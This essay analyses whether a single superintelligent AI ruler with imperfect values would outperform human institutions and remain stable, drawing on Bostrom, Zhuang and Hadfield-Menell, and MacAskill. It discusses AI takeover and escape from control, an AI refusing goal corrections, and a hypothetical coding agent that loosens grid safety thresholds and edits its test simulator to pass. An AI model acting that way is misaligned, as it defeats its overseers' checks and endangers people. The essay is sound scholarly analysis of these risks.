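# Rule by a single imperfect AI: how it compares with human institutions, and whether it could stay stable

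## What a single ruling AI is and what is being asked

A single ruling AI is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human, that holds supreme power over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* says that public debate about AI risk mostly focuses on either mild harms, such as unemployment, or human extinction caused by an AI fixated on some random goal. An AI ruler with good but imperfect values fits neither case. The two questions here are whether its rule would be worse than the institutions people have now or could build instead, and whether its rule would last or fail from within.

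### The definition and its range

The general name for such an order is a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

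The first power is the hardest to achieve. A state that is merely the strongest in the world lacks it, because a rival might catch up. Even a government of the whole Earth would lack it if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. The universe could hold many singletons, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to the same level. Bostrom also allows cases with no ruler in the usual sense. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, in which case the values and the people who hold them would together make up the "agency". Or a moral code might spread until it governed everyone. Its followers would be required to favor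 one another, and once enough agents followed it and could monitor and enforce compliance, holdouts would do better to join. If the code prescribed enough to coordinate behavior toward goals across world society, the result would be a singleton. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A single ruling AI might be one enormous system or a tightly coordinated collective, as long as one agency makes the final decisions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on philosophical theories of group agency to suggest that many AI agents could form one "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. The group could get around the limits of any one design by dividing up the work.

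The definition also leaves open how much the ruler interferes in daily life. A singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals. A superintelligent machine might work almost undetectably, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults people associate with large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement. *Singleton*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, adds that a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might obliterate it upon coming to power.

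Some critics doubt that unified control can be so light. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) claims that virtually every system with rigid top-down control breeds pressure to challenge or redistribute that control, and that nature tends toward decentralized networks. The argument is an analogy from organisms and human organizations, and it applies to rigid control. A singleton that tolerated wide diversity below the top level would avoid part of the objection, though it would still have to keep any member from becoming a rival.

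### World governments, monopolies and rival AIs

A world government in the ordinary sense is one type of singleton, provided its members cannot defy it. The moral code above would create a singleton without a government. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious efforts so far to set up limited forms of world government. Neither has ever had the power to put down every challenge to its authority.

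A market monopoly also differs from a single ruling AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI with human-level general ability radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. A company that owned such an AI might own most of what the world produces, but it would not be supreme as long as some government could tax it or break it up. The distinction would disappear if political institutions were so damaged that nobody could restrain the owner.

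The third neighboring case is a world of several competing AIs, none of which can dominate the rest. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers AIs that cooperate, compete, or collude against humans. It conjectures that peace would probably require every advanced AI to expect a net loss from seizing power, because a single AI that expected to gain could set off an arms race that drew in the others. Good intentions would not remove the difficulty. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about all living beings on Earth, and the first might look purely evil to the second. They expect several AIs either to share the world peacefully or to fight until one, or a small group, forms a singleton. A world of rival AIs might therefore lead to rule by a single AI.

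### Superintelligence, alignment, self-modification and lock-in

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defines it similarly. Researchers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The term describes only ability, and a superintelligence would not rule if humans kept it under control or if it faced rivals of equal strength.

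Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those its makers, or humanity, intended. It can fail even when the makers mean well. Turchin and Denkenberger retell a standard example in which builders tell an AI to increase human happiness and to measure success by counting smiles, and the AI covers the universe with printed smiles. An AI aligned with its makers can also be harmful, since a hacker could build one whose goal was to kill everyone.

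An agent engages in self-modification when it changes its own code, parameters or goals, or builds a successor to replace itself. In the more radical form that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, the AI rewrites its source code, tests the result, stops the running version and starts the new one. Self-modification is one way an AI might become superintelligent, because each version could be better at designing the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a cycle are arguably already visible in AI coding agents' work on AI engineering. Self-modification could also change a ruling AI's goals after it has taken power.

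Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. The LessWrong post *what is lock in* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life originating on Earth. Riedel's argument requires both a singleton and constant values. An AI with strong rivals could not impose its values on the future even if they never changed, and an unchallenged AI whose values changed would lock in only its own rule.

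### Whether one will ever exist

No AI holds supreme power today, and researchers dispute whether any ever will. Rendall and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as still to come, though they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade. They say a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace the anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch."

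Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is the broader prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it "more likely true than not." His main evidence is a historical trend toward larger units of social organization, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance and AI to make a singleton easier to create, and thought that whoever gained a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. But he also thought that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralized control harder, and that people who judged a singleton's drawbacks or risks too great might resist it.

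The trend toward larger political units is weaker evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis than it first appears, because the growth could stop at a few large blocs. The hypothesis also covers more than rule by an AI. A democratic world republic in the distant future would confirm it, so Bostrom's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is doesn't give the chance that an AI will rule.

Skeptics give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to a singleton. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) disputes the scenario in which one AI reads everything humans have written, improves itself within days and disables its competitors. It argues that data alone is not a source of knowledge, that the bottleneck is how fast humans can transfer knowledge, and that there would be several such agents. It concludes that the singleton scenario should not be a serious concern. The argument doesn't support so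 broad a conclusion, because it addresses a sudden takeover by one system but not a slower takeover or a merger of several AIs. Other doubts apply to any route that depends on a technological lead. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and that others think espionage would soon eliminate any advantage.

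*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that most people imagine AI development culminating in a single superintelligent agent, when teams or communities of models might serve better. The paper criticizes how developers and researchers think about their goal, but its argument is compatible with a singleton, since a community of models could still act as one agency at the top.

### The two questions

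The first question takes the AI's power as given. It asks whether the world would go worse under a superintelligent AI with good but morally imperfect values than under a baseline, meaning the arrangement its rule is compared with. An AI is morally imperfect if there is some gap between what it values or does and what it ought to value or do. The baseline could be the institutions people have now or whatever they could build instead, such as reformed states, a democratic world republic or a balance among several AIs. The AI might compare well with the first and badly with the second. Bostrom notes in favor of singletons that every one of them could solve global coordination problems, and against them that one that goes bad takes a whole civilization with it. The harm done in creating a singleton is a separate matter, since an attempt to create one by force could be ruinous even if the rule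 that followed were excellent.

The second question is whether such a ruler would persist, meaning that it stays in power and its values stay roughly the same. An AI might rule for a long time while its goals drifted into something its makers would not recognize, or it might keep its goals but lose the ability to act on them. The relevant causes are internal, such as faulty self-modification, decay, conflict among the system's parts, or halting. A singleton can by definition prevent internal threats to its supremacy, but it could later lose that ability, so the definition does not guarantee that it will last. Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

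### Four cases

The answers to the two questions combine into four cases, where "good" and "bad" mean better and worse than the baseline. Let *g* be how much better the world goes each year under the AI than under the baseline (negative if the AI is worse). Let *T* be the number of years its rule lasts, and *L* the loss people suffer if it collapses. The net benefit of the AI's rule over the baseline is then *gT* − *L*. In reality *g* would vary over time, but treating it as constant is enough to separate the cases.

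If the ruler is good and stable, *g* is positive, *T* is very large and *L* is never incurred, so each further year adds to the benefit.

If the ruler is good but unstable, the benefit ends early and people suffer the loss *L*, whose size depends on how much they have come to rely on the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if an AI singleton halts, all the systems it controls stop working, which might include critical infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs. Robots could also keep running without supervision and develop dangerous behavior. They argue that a more advanced singleton could fail more dangerously, though they consider late halting unlikely. A short period of excellent rule could therefore leave people worse off than if the AI had never ruled.

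*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) calls one version of this pattern "ephemeral realization": humanity puts mature technology to good use at first, but in a way that is bound to degenerate. Bostrom's example is a split into competing factions after the last good chance to form a singleton has passed. The decline in that example comes from the lack of a singleton, whereas a good but unstable AI would cause the decline by failing. Bostrom distinguishes ephemeral realization from "subsequent ruination", in which the initial arrangement is sound and later events destroy it. He thinks subsequent ruination may be very improbable, partly because a superintelligent civilization would be better at foreseeing danger.

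If the ruler is bad and stable, each further year adds to the harm, the reverse of the first case. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes two examples. In one, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. In the other, a stable and intolerant world government, perhaps based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, allows only a small part of the possible good. The two could coincide if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

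When the ruler is bad and unstable, its fall ends the harm it does, but people who depend on it still suffer the loss *L*. They end up better off only if the harm they avoid outweighs that loss and nothing worse takes over. If a mildly bad ruler runs the food supply, its collapse in the near term could easily do more harm than its continued rule.

Bostrom's category for a permanent failure of this kind, "flawed realization", uses a different standard of "bad" than the baseline does. A future counts as dismally flawed if it achieves only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized, and as irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right. An AI could govern much better than today's states and still meet both conditions, by making life pleasant while closing off most of what people might have gone on to achieve. The longer its rule lasts, the less sense it makes to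 compare it with today's institutions, because they might have improved over centuries.

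## Moral imperfection: its kinds and the cost of small errors

Whether *g*, the yearly benefit of an AI's rule over the baseline, is positive depends on what is wrong with the AI's values and how much harm the fault does. Turchin and Denkenberger list many ways in which an AI built to be benevolent could do great harm. Their cases are hypothetical and mostly extreme, but they fall into different kinds.

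### Six kinds of imperfection

An AI has a missing value if it gives no weight to something that matters. One of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples is a ruler that keeps people in jail-like conditions to prevent physical injury. The ruler is right to care about their safety, but it doesn't care whether they run their own lives, so they end up living like pets or children. Another AI might protect every individual but destroy small groups and organizations, which would be a serious loss because most human values are social.

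An AI can also care about the right things in the wrong proportions. If it weighs each possible outcome by multiplying its size by its probability, an enormous outcome can dominate the decision even when it is extremely unlikely. Such an AI might kill everyone alive today because of a small chance that people will suffer infinitely in the future. It would be right to care about suffering, but it would give too much weight to a remote chance of it.

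An AI could be wrong about who counts morally by including too few beings or too many. It might take "humans" to mean only white males, or it might include animals, computers, unborn people and extraterrestrials. The broader view could also be deadly, since the AI might end humanity if it concluded that people threatened future non-human civilizations. But counting animals may be correct, so it is hard to tell a wrong view of who counts from a correct view that people dislike.

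Partiality is different, because a partial ruler can agree that everyone counts and still favor one group. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that tries to work out humanity's ideal values but arrives at those of one group, such as liberal white males or Chinese communists. The AI would want what is good for everyone, but people outside the group might not think the life it gave them was good.

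Mistaken moral beliefs are most dangerous when the AI holds them with confidence. *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill's essay with Fin Moorhouse in his *Better Futures* (2025), gives an example from the theory of well-being. Hedonists think that only conscious experience makes a life go well. A ruler certain of this might fill the world with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge and friendship also matter in themselves, that world has lost almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a world of striving and achievement wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss. False beliefs about facts can do similar damage. An AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people to send them to paradise.

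Finally, an AI can carry out good values badly, typically by reading an instruction too literally. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Its score goes up while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. Turchin and Denkenberger think almost any short set of commands can be misread this way, and that this is one reason human legal systems are so large.

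The kinds of moral imperfection overlap. The ruler that locks people up for their safety might give autonomy no weight or merely too little, and the difference greatly affects how much harm the error does.

### The claim that value is fragile

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that a small error in an AI's values could leave the future almost worthless. He holds that human value has many parts, and that losing just one could be enough. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings that come with discovery and love without caring whether anyone had discovered or loved anything. Yudkowsky also imagined a future in which real discoveries continue but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this was possible.

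Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not recognize or fix such a mistake, because an AI judges its goals by the goals it has. An AI that doesn't mind repetition has no reason to regard repetition as a fault, however intelligent it is. He also thinks that the human appetite for novelty is a peculiar product of evolution, and that most goal-directed agents would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

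These examples remove a value completely, which is a small error only in the sense that it is one value among many. A mind that disliked repetition 10% less than people do might just lead a slightly duller life. The argument also depends on an AI pursuing its goals to the extreme with nobody able to stop it. Rivals might prevent that in a world of many AIs, but a single ruling AI has no rivals by definition.

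The same reasoning applies to differences between people. If any difference in values becomes ruinous when those values are pursued to an extreme, then one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless by another's standards. Anyone who fully accepts the argument should therefore also worry about a human with the same power. Those who think ordinary human differences are tolerable have to explain why an AI's would not be.

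### Optimizing an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized part of this argument as a theorem. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot a proxy, a goal that stands in for what the human wants but includes only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its proxy score, which either reaches the highest value the limits allow or, if nothing caps it, grows without bound.

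If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

That outcome need not be terrible, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is terrible. Write *U*(*s*) for the human's utility in a state *s*, and call a state feasible if the available resources permit it. The condition is that, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimization eventually lowers the human's utility to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted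 attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, without compactness, the robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If we assume for simplicity that none can fall below zero, a system that maximized only the sum of revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others drop to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the original simulation, utility rises at first and then falls, so early success is poor evidence that a system's goal includes everything its designers care about.

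Now suppose the system values all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement 10% too much weight and the other two 10% too little. The total comes to 19.9, which is about 0.5% less than the available value, compared with a loss of about 30% when two attributes are left out.

The second figure is small because the constraint makes each attribute harder to increase as it grows. If the attributes traded off one for one, a system that maximized a weighted sum would put everything into the attributes with the highest weight, however narrow their lead. A wrong weighting can therefore be harmless or as bad as an omission, depending on how the goods trade off and whether the AI values balance among them.

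The theorem does not cover a ruling AI that cares about everything people care about but gives those things slightly wrong weights. It is more relevant to an AI that omits something nobody thought to include, or something whose value people have yet to recognize.

Marklund and colleagues drop the assumption that the goal leaves out whole attributes. They study an AI that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed goal defined over outcomes, which may be learned from human feedback. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two cases. In the first, an untrained robot acts without knowledge and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot pursues a random goal and may rearrange the whole world.

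Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the goal to contain at least (1/*p*) × *D* bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here *p* is the highest average chance, for any particular outcome, that a capable AI could bring it about by trying. *D* is a statistical measure of how far the result of pursuing a random goal is from the safety threshold. If outcomes are whole detailed histories, *p* is tiny, because any one history is usually out of reach and the designer needs many acceptable alternatives. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

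The bound can also be small. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the random-goal figure is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. This is a minimum, and the real requirement could be much larger. But the theorem gives a prohibitive number only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among possible outcomes or *p* is far smaller than in this example.

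The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the AI can't infer anything about one outcome from how good another is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the result to clusters of outcomes, where the AI generalizes perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. Human values are more closely related than that. For example, someone who learns that people hate being burned can guess that they also hate being frozen. It is still an open question how much information an AI needs when it generalizes well.

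Another theorem in the same paper is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's wishes is enough for there to be some goal that improves on the starting point, as long as the AI optimizes it gently enough. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers apply a similar limit when they stop training early or keep a model close to its original behavior. Nobody could impose that limit on a single ruling AI from outside, so the AI would have to restrain itself.

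### How far a nearly good future falls short

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much value a future can lose without anyone noticing that something is wrong. They assign a value of 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a "best feasible future", one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future worth 0.5 is as good as an even gamble between those two outcomes, and they call anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

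Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. They argue that even this future could be worth well under 0.5, because its population might be far too small, or its people might adopt the wrong theory of well-being or divide the resources of space badly.

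For example, there may be no safe way to treat digital minds. If people own them, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If people give them full voting rights, the minds might multiply until they hold most of the votes. Nearly everything worthwhile could then disappear, according to views that give special importance to human values.

To explain how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several factors. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

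The same idea applies to an AI ruler. Suppose value has ten dimensions and the AI gets each of them 90% right. Total value is then 0.90 if it is the average of the ten, but about 0.35 (0.9¹⁰) if it is their product.

| Scores on ten dimensions of value | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

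Some goods seem to multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a life that goes well in every respect except for severe depression may be much closer to average than to excellent. But the figure of 0.35, the product of ten scores of 0.90, also depends on how many dimensions one counts. Splitting each dimension into two halves, each 90% right, lowers the product to about 0.12 without changing anything about the world. And if the future were only as good as its weakest dimension, the same ten scores would give 0.90. One therefore has to show that the dimensions of value multiply, not just that they depend on each other.

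The product rule also applies to the human institutions the AI is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that they got each dimension 70% right. Their product would be about 0.03, and the AI's 0.35 would be roughly twelve times higher. An AI with perfect scores on nine dimensions would fall below those institutions only if it scored less than about 3% on the tenth. The product rule is therefore compatible with a large advantage for the AI. It counts against the AI when the AI fails almost completely on one dimension and human institutions do not.

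*No Easy Eutopia* is also limited as evidence against a well-meaning ruler because it assumes that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. The *Better Futures* series compares a great future to a flying machine. Very few ways of shaping metal produce one, but people build them constantly because they are trying to. A ruling AI with mostly good values would also be trying to bring about a great future, so the rarity of such futures doesn't show that it would fail. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against picturing a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren or hollow. Today's world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth only that fraction.

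### Goals with diminishing returns

One reply is that the AI would not push its own goals without limit. If its goals have diminishing returns, it gains less from each extra unit of resources, so it could satisfy other people's values with little loss to its own goals.

Diminishing returns alone are not enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot keeps taking resources from the attributes its goal omits as long as more of the attributes it mentions is always at least slightly better. The reply works if the AI's goals level off completely, or if the AI gives every important value at least some weight. For instance, suppose an AI values each good by the logarithm of the resources it devotes to it, multiplied by a weight. It then divides resources in proportion to the weights, so a value with 1% of the total weight receives 1% of the resources, and a value with zero weight receives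 none. If the AI commands a million times what humanity has now, the value with 1% of the weight still gets ten thousand times humanity's present total.

The reply is weaker on diminishing returns in what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make these returns part of a sufficient condition for the loss. Each extra unit of a favored good eventually adds almost nothing, while the cuts to everything else keep doing harm.

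A separate version concerns the size of the future. If value has an upper limit, a common-sense utopia might come close to it and lose little of the available value by leaving most of the universe unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this version hard to sustain. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that value rises almost linearly with the resources humanity uses, and a small civilization again loses nearly all of the available value.

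If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how a view combines good and bad. Suppose it limits each separately, treats the two symmetrically, and counts a single-star utopia as mostly great. Then if a civilization spread over 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, it creates a star system's worth of them, enough to stop the future from being mostly great. Subtracting bad from good before applying the limit avoids that problem, but then, when the amounts of good and bad are vast, a relatively tiny change in either can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that tolerant views of this sort are probably wrong. Their conclusion rests on judgments about which views are plausible, and it leaves out moral views that cannot place every outcome on a single scale.

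### Learned values that are close enough

The AI researcher Katja Grace and others reply that an AI could learn human values closely enough, and they deny that a realistic AI would be missing an important one. Modern developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and feedback, rather than writing out a list of values that might omit one such as boredom. Similarly, an image generator trained on photographs of faces normally includes the nose without needing a list of features. Its errors tend to be small and spread across the whole picture, more like the wrong weights in the recommendation example than the omitted attributes.

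This reply fits the evidence about learning better than Yudkowsky's examples do, and it challenges the independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues. But producing a typical face is easier than finding the image that a face classifier rates highest, and that search can turn up patterns no person would call a face. A model of human values could likewise be accurate for familiar situations yet go wrong on the unfamiliar arrangements a superintelligence might create. The reply is more convincing for a ruler that keeps the world fairly recognizable than for one that searches every possible future for the highest score.

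### An AI that keeps learning

The last reply is that the AI's goal need not be fixed. In one variant of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. If the robot might wreck something important for a negligible gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. If it sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so serves its goal, the human can secure steady improvement by repeatedly choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. In another variant, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain for the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit this is hard to build, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. In the model, combining regular updates with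 this protection for omitted attributes leads to the best feasible state.

Both arrangements need someone who can still change the goal. A single ruling AI might be able to refuse such a change, so its openness to correction would have to come from its own values. It could treat its moral views as uncertain and keep looking for evidence that they are wrong. That would give it a reason to avoid irreversible decisions even when it was fairly confident.

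A moral parliament is one way to do this. The AI divides its confidence among several moral theories, gives each theory imaginary delegates in proportion, and acts on the bargain the delegates would strike. Delegates could give way on some issues to win the one they care about most, so those representing a plausible theory need not lose everything they care about. This would guard against an AI so confident in hedonism that it replaces everyone with happiness machines.

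The AI would still need a rule for comparing theories, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with equal confidence in three views. One has no limit on good or bad, one limits both, and the third limits only the good. They then compare two options:

- The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
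- The risky option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

One method assumes that the distance between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, then averages them. With the essay's illustrative values, and the worst feasible future as the dystopia, the safe option scores about 0.53 and the risky one about −333. A second method, which equalizes the spread of each view's values, puts the safe option only slightly ahead. A third, which compares the views in pairs based on where they seem to agree, strongly favors the risky option. Two AIs with identical moral uncertainty could therefore make opposite choices about the world's future if they used different methods.

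Under extrapolated volition, an AI works out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and acts on that. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on the wishes on which people would converge. Turchin and Denkenberger object that the most widely shared values might be those of tribal societies, which could include pleasure in killing and war. Extrapolating away from tribal values might produce no agreement, or agreement only within one group. The procedure also requires deciding whose wishes to extrapolate, and a mistake at the start about who counts could shape everything the AI later learned.

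## The institutions a single AI would replace and the problems they leave unsolved

How a ruling AI compares with human governments depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the AI's faults. An AI with slightly wrong values might waste most of the future's potential and still do better than the governments it replaced. It might also govern well by today's standards but do worse than those governments would have done after a century of reform.

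### Four baselines

When people compare a single AI with human institutions, they usually have in mind today's system of sovereign states and markets. No authority stands above the states. International bodies can offer aid or access to markets, but they generally can't use force against a state that defies them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build nuclear weapons.

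Improved liberal democracies would be harder for an AI to beat. They would keep elections and markets, which let people drop bad governments and products, and they might also forecast better and have less corruption. But governing well does not settle disputes between countries. For example, two well-run democracies could still race to build a weapon that voters in both would rather nobody had.

A democratic world government could settle such disputes, because it would hold the monopoly on legitimate force that states now claim within their own borders. It would also be a singleton, so much of the case for a ruling AI also supports a world republic. But a world republic would be difficult to establish and maintain. As Assadi points out, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that did so for a million years would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth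 stops supporting life.

One could also compare the single AI with a balance among several AIs. Such a balance would resemble the present system, but with more capable players. It would improve on that system only if AIs turned out to be better than governments at making and keeping agreements.

Rule by an AI should be compared with what would actually happen without it, which depends on the circumstances. A mediocre AI ruler would be better than a war between nuclear powers but worse than a century of peaceful reform. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a peacekeeping AI for a world in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and war looks possible.

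### The nirvana objection

The economist Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticized a habit he saw in public policy economics of judging an existing arrangement inefficient because it fell short of an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana approach" and preferred a "comparative institution approach", in which economists look for the real alternative that would cope best with the problem. They can still use an ideal as a standard if they measure every alternative against it and choose the one likely to fall least short.

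Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. People assume that the grass is greener elsewhere, so that if markets fail, government must do better. They expect a free lunch, forgetting that removing an imperfection takes resources. And they suppose that people could be different, as if a new arrangement would end selfishness or caution.

The objection counts against some critics of a ruling AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best feasible future, but this gives no reason to prefer today's states, which fall even further short. An argument against an AI's rule has to show that some available alternative would be less imperfect in practice, not only that the AI's values are imperfect.

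This objection applies equally to the AI's advocates. A list of wars and environmental disasters that governments failed to prevent does not show that an AI would prevent them without doing unacceptable harm. As Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) points out, a government's solution to a market failure has to pass through self-interested legislators and regulators before it takes effect. A ruling AI would go through a similar process. Companies or governments would build it, probably in a hurry, and powerful states would bargain over its goals. The night-watchman proposal concedes that China might agree to a peacekeeping AI only if its rules made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. Today's states should therefore be compared with the AI that such a process would produce, including the chance that it turns out badly.

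Demsetz's method works best when the alternatives have track records, but neither a superintelligent ruler nor a democratic world government has one. Any comparison must therefore rest on forecasts, and we can ask only that these be equally realistic about each alternative. Anyone who assumes that the AI's makers will succeed should also allow for some success in reforming democracies. If we expect politicians to stay selfish, we should expect the same of those who would set the AI's goals.

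### Coordination problems

The main argument for any singleton is that some problems persist because nobody is in charge of everyone. In a collective action problem, each actor gets the whole benefit of an action but shares the harm with others, so they all do too much of it. Bostrom lists several such problems that he thinks may be unsolvable as long as there are many independent powers at the top level.

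Arms races are the most familiar of these problems. They are expensive even when they don't end in war, and they push people to take risks that none of them would take alone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) illustrates this with the first nuclear bomb. Before the test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Suppose they had found a 1% chance of killing everything on Earth, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, as a ruler without rivals could have done, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

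The second problem is a race for the resources of space. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson developed a model in which, without a singleton, competing colonists use up these resources trying to claim more. Assadi describes how colonists who devote any resources to other purposes gradually fall behind those who devote everything to spreading. Eventually the universe might belong to beings whose main goal is to reproduce.

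Competition on Earth could have a similar effect. Bostrom argued in 2004 that there is no firm reason to expect evolution always to push in good directions. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve quickly to suit their jobs, becoming more committed to work or more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience altogether because it didn't help them compete. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed.

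The spread of farming is a historical example of this. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Assadi suggests that most people, given the choice, would not have chosen the change.

This case also shows why competition is hard to judge by its early results. Farming eventually made modern wealth and medicine possible, and a singleton that protected the foragers might have prevented both. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, and leaves open whether it would be good or bad. Today's world came largely from such processes and contains much that is valuable. The argument for a ruler also depends on its choices being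 better than the unplanned result, which is less obvious when its values are imperfect.

### Cheap weapons of mass destruction

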